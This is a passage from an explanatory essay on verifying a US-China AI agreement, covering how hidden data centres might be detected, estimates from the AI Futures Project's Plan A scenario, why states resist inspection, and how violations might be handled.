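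Better monitoring hardware also helps mostly at declared sites. A meter can show that a known chip did only what its owner declared, but nobody will have attached one to a chip in a hidden data centre. Inspectors have to rely on chip records and people to find those sites.

A cheating government will choose the method that is least likely to be detected. If inspectors had a 95% chance of spotting a false declaration but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden site, the chance of catching a cheating government would be about 30%.

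### How long a secret project might last

The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate what a hidden programme could accomplish. Its Plan A would move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both the United States and China can audit. The project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence until 2040, and describes it as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

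Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, summarises the main numbers in *Introducing Plan A*. The forecasters expect the two countries to find 98.5% of existing chips by using customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. They calculate that a secret project with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion (AI systems improving AI faster and faster) and gain a decisive advantage from it.

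The result depends on several assumptions:

- **Hidden chips.** If the United States carries out the plan competently, a Chinese effort that starts a year before the deal can divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence.
- **Relative size.** In one branch of the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million in early 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research. The project therefore has about one two-hundredth of the research compute.
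- **Algorithms.** The governments let AI advance mainly by adding chips at declared sites and hold back new algorithms, because a secret project can copy an algorithm but can't copy chips.

The decade is an estimate of how long the project would need, not how long it could stay hidden. It also depends on the project's size relative to the rest of the world, which is irrelevant if AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability. Running at 40% of peak speed, 500,000 H100s could repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in 29 days.

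Guesses about detection are rougher. One reader of Plan A put the chance that spies would uncover a secret project at over 70%, in a world where the great powers had already dismantled their chip factories. When spies find a project matters as much as whether they find it. Suppose intelligence agencies had an independent 20% chance of finding a site in each year it operated. Their chance of finding it would be 9% during the 146-day run in the earlier example, but 89% over ten years. The ten-year figure is too optimistic, because a site that survives the first year is probably well hidden. A project that couldn't replace its chips as they wore out also might not last a decade.

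Plan A therefore protects much better against a long secret race than against a single training run. Its forecast would also fail if someone discovered a far more efficient way to train AI. In the discussion after the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic thought such a discovery was likely and wanted to restrict what researchers could publish. Another participant pointed out that officials in Washington and Beijing would still know the method, and either government could use it secretly on hidden chips.

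### Why each side may refuse to be inspected

More inspections would shorten the time to detection, but they would also reveal more about the inspected country. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose research is cited in War on the Rocks, argue that arms control is rare because the access a state needs to confirm that its rival is complying can also expose the rival's weaknesses, which the state could exploit in a war.

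How hard an agreement is to verify depends on the technology it covers. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise, so satellites can count them without anyone entering the base. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector who looks inside may learn a company's trade secrets. AI data centres fall between the two. Large ones are as conspicuous as silos, but a single cluster may do commercial, scientific and military work in the same week.

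Even a short report can reveal a lot. Repeated statements that a laboratory has stayed within its limits could show how often it runs experiments, and records of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing is.

The conflict is probably sharpest over undeclared sites. A government that wanted to hide a data centre would be tempted to put it on a military base or inside an intelligence agency, where an honest government would also be least willing to admit foreign inspectors, so a refusal would prove little. Under nuclear rules, inspectors may presume that a country that won't cooperate has something to hide, and Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could treat refusal as a violation in itself. That would put pressure on cheats, but it might also deter honest governments from signing.

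Sharing the locations of declared sites may be easier than it sounds. Baker and colleagues note that a rival could use such a list to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Protecting secrets inside the sites is harder. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests testing sensitive models in neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together. Recent chips can also run a test that shows both sides only the result, though the board doubts that this safeguard would withstand every attack by a state.

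In a November 2026 research paper for the Safe AI Forum, Shih and 11 colleagues examine how China and the United States could turn broad commitments into claims that someone can check. They discuss three approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and say the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. They also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust.

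Official talks are at an earlier stage. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios and Reuters. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Institute for Progress wants the American government to use these talks to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of checking that they are followed. *Verification for International AI Governance*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that research now can reduce the cost and security risks of verification, which could make a later agreement easier.

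### After the discovery

After a hidden site is found, it still has to be shut down. In the reference case, the two countries would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. Koopmanschap and Barten don't analyse how the countries would respond. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, argues that the plan describes in detail how to make compute visible but includes no procedures for making decisions.

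The first evidence would probably be ambiguous, such as a gap in the chip records or an unexplained power line. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors take increasingly disruptive steps: asking for an explanation, investigating the site, demanding closer monitoring, and then calling for a temporary shutdown or partial penalties. If the evidence proved reliable, the other country could respond with sanctions, tighter export controls, cyberattacks or, at the extreme, bombing. It could also stop complying with the agreement.

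All of this takes time, and the training run may finish first. If an agency noticed the 20,000-chip site on day 60 of its 146-day run, the two governments would have 86 days to exchange explanations, arrange a visit and argue about the findings. Closing the site after that wouldn't remove any copies of the model.

The accused government might also blame a company. Baker and colleagues suggest judging that claim by who reports the violation. A government that promptly reports a secret site it discovers on its own territory is probably not behind it, while one that stays silent about a site it should have noticed may be.

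The parties to an AI agreement would need to settle the penalties in advance to avoid the years of failed talks that followed Iran's breaches. The penalties would have to be severe enough to deter a government that expected to gain a great deal from cheating.

Detection doesn't have to achieve as much in the reference case as it would under a ban. If one country finds that the other is training in secret, it has the warning it joined the agreement to get, and it can speed up its own work even if nobody punishes the violation. If it responded that way under a ban on dangerous training, there would be two forbidden models instead of one.
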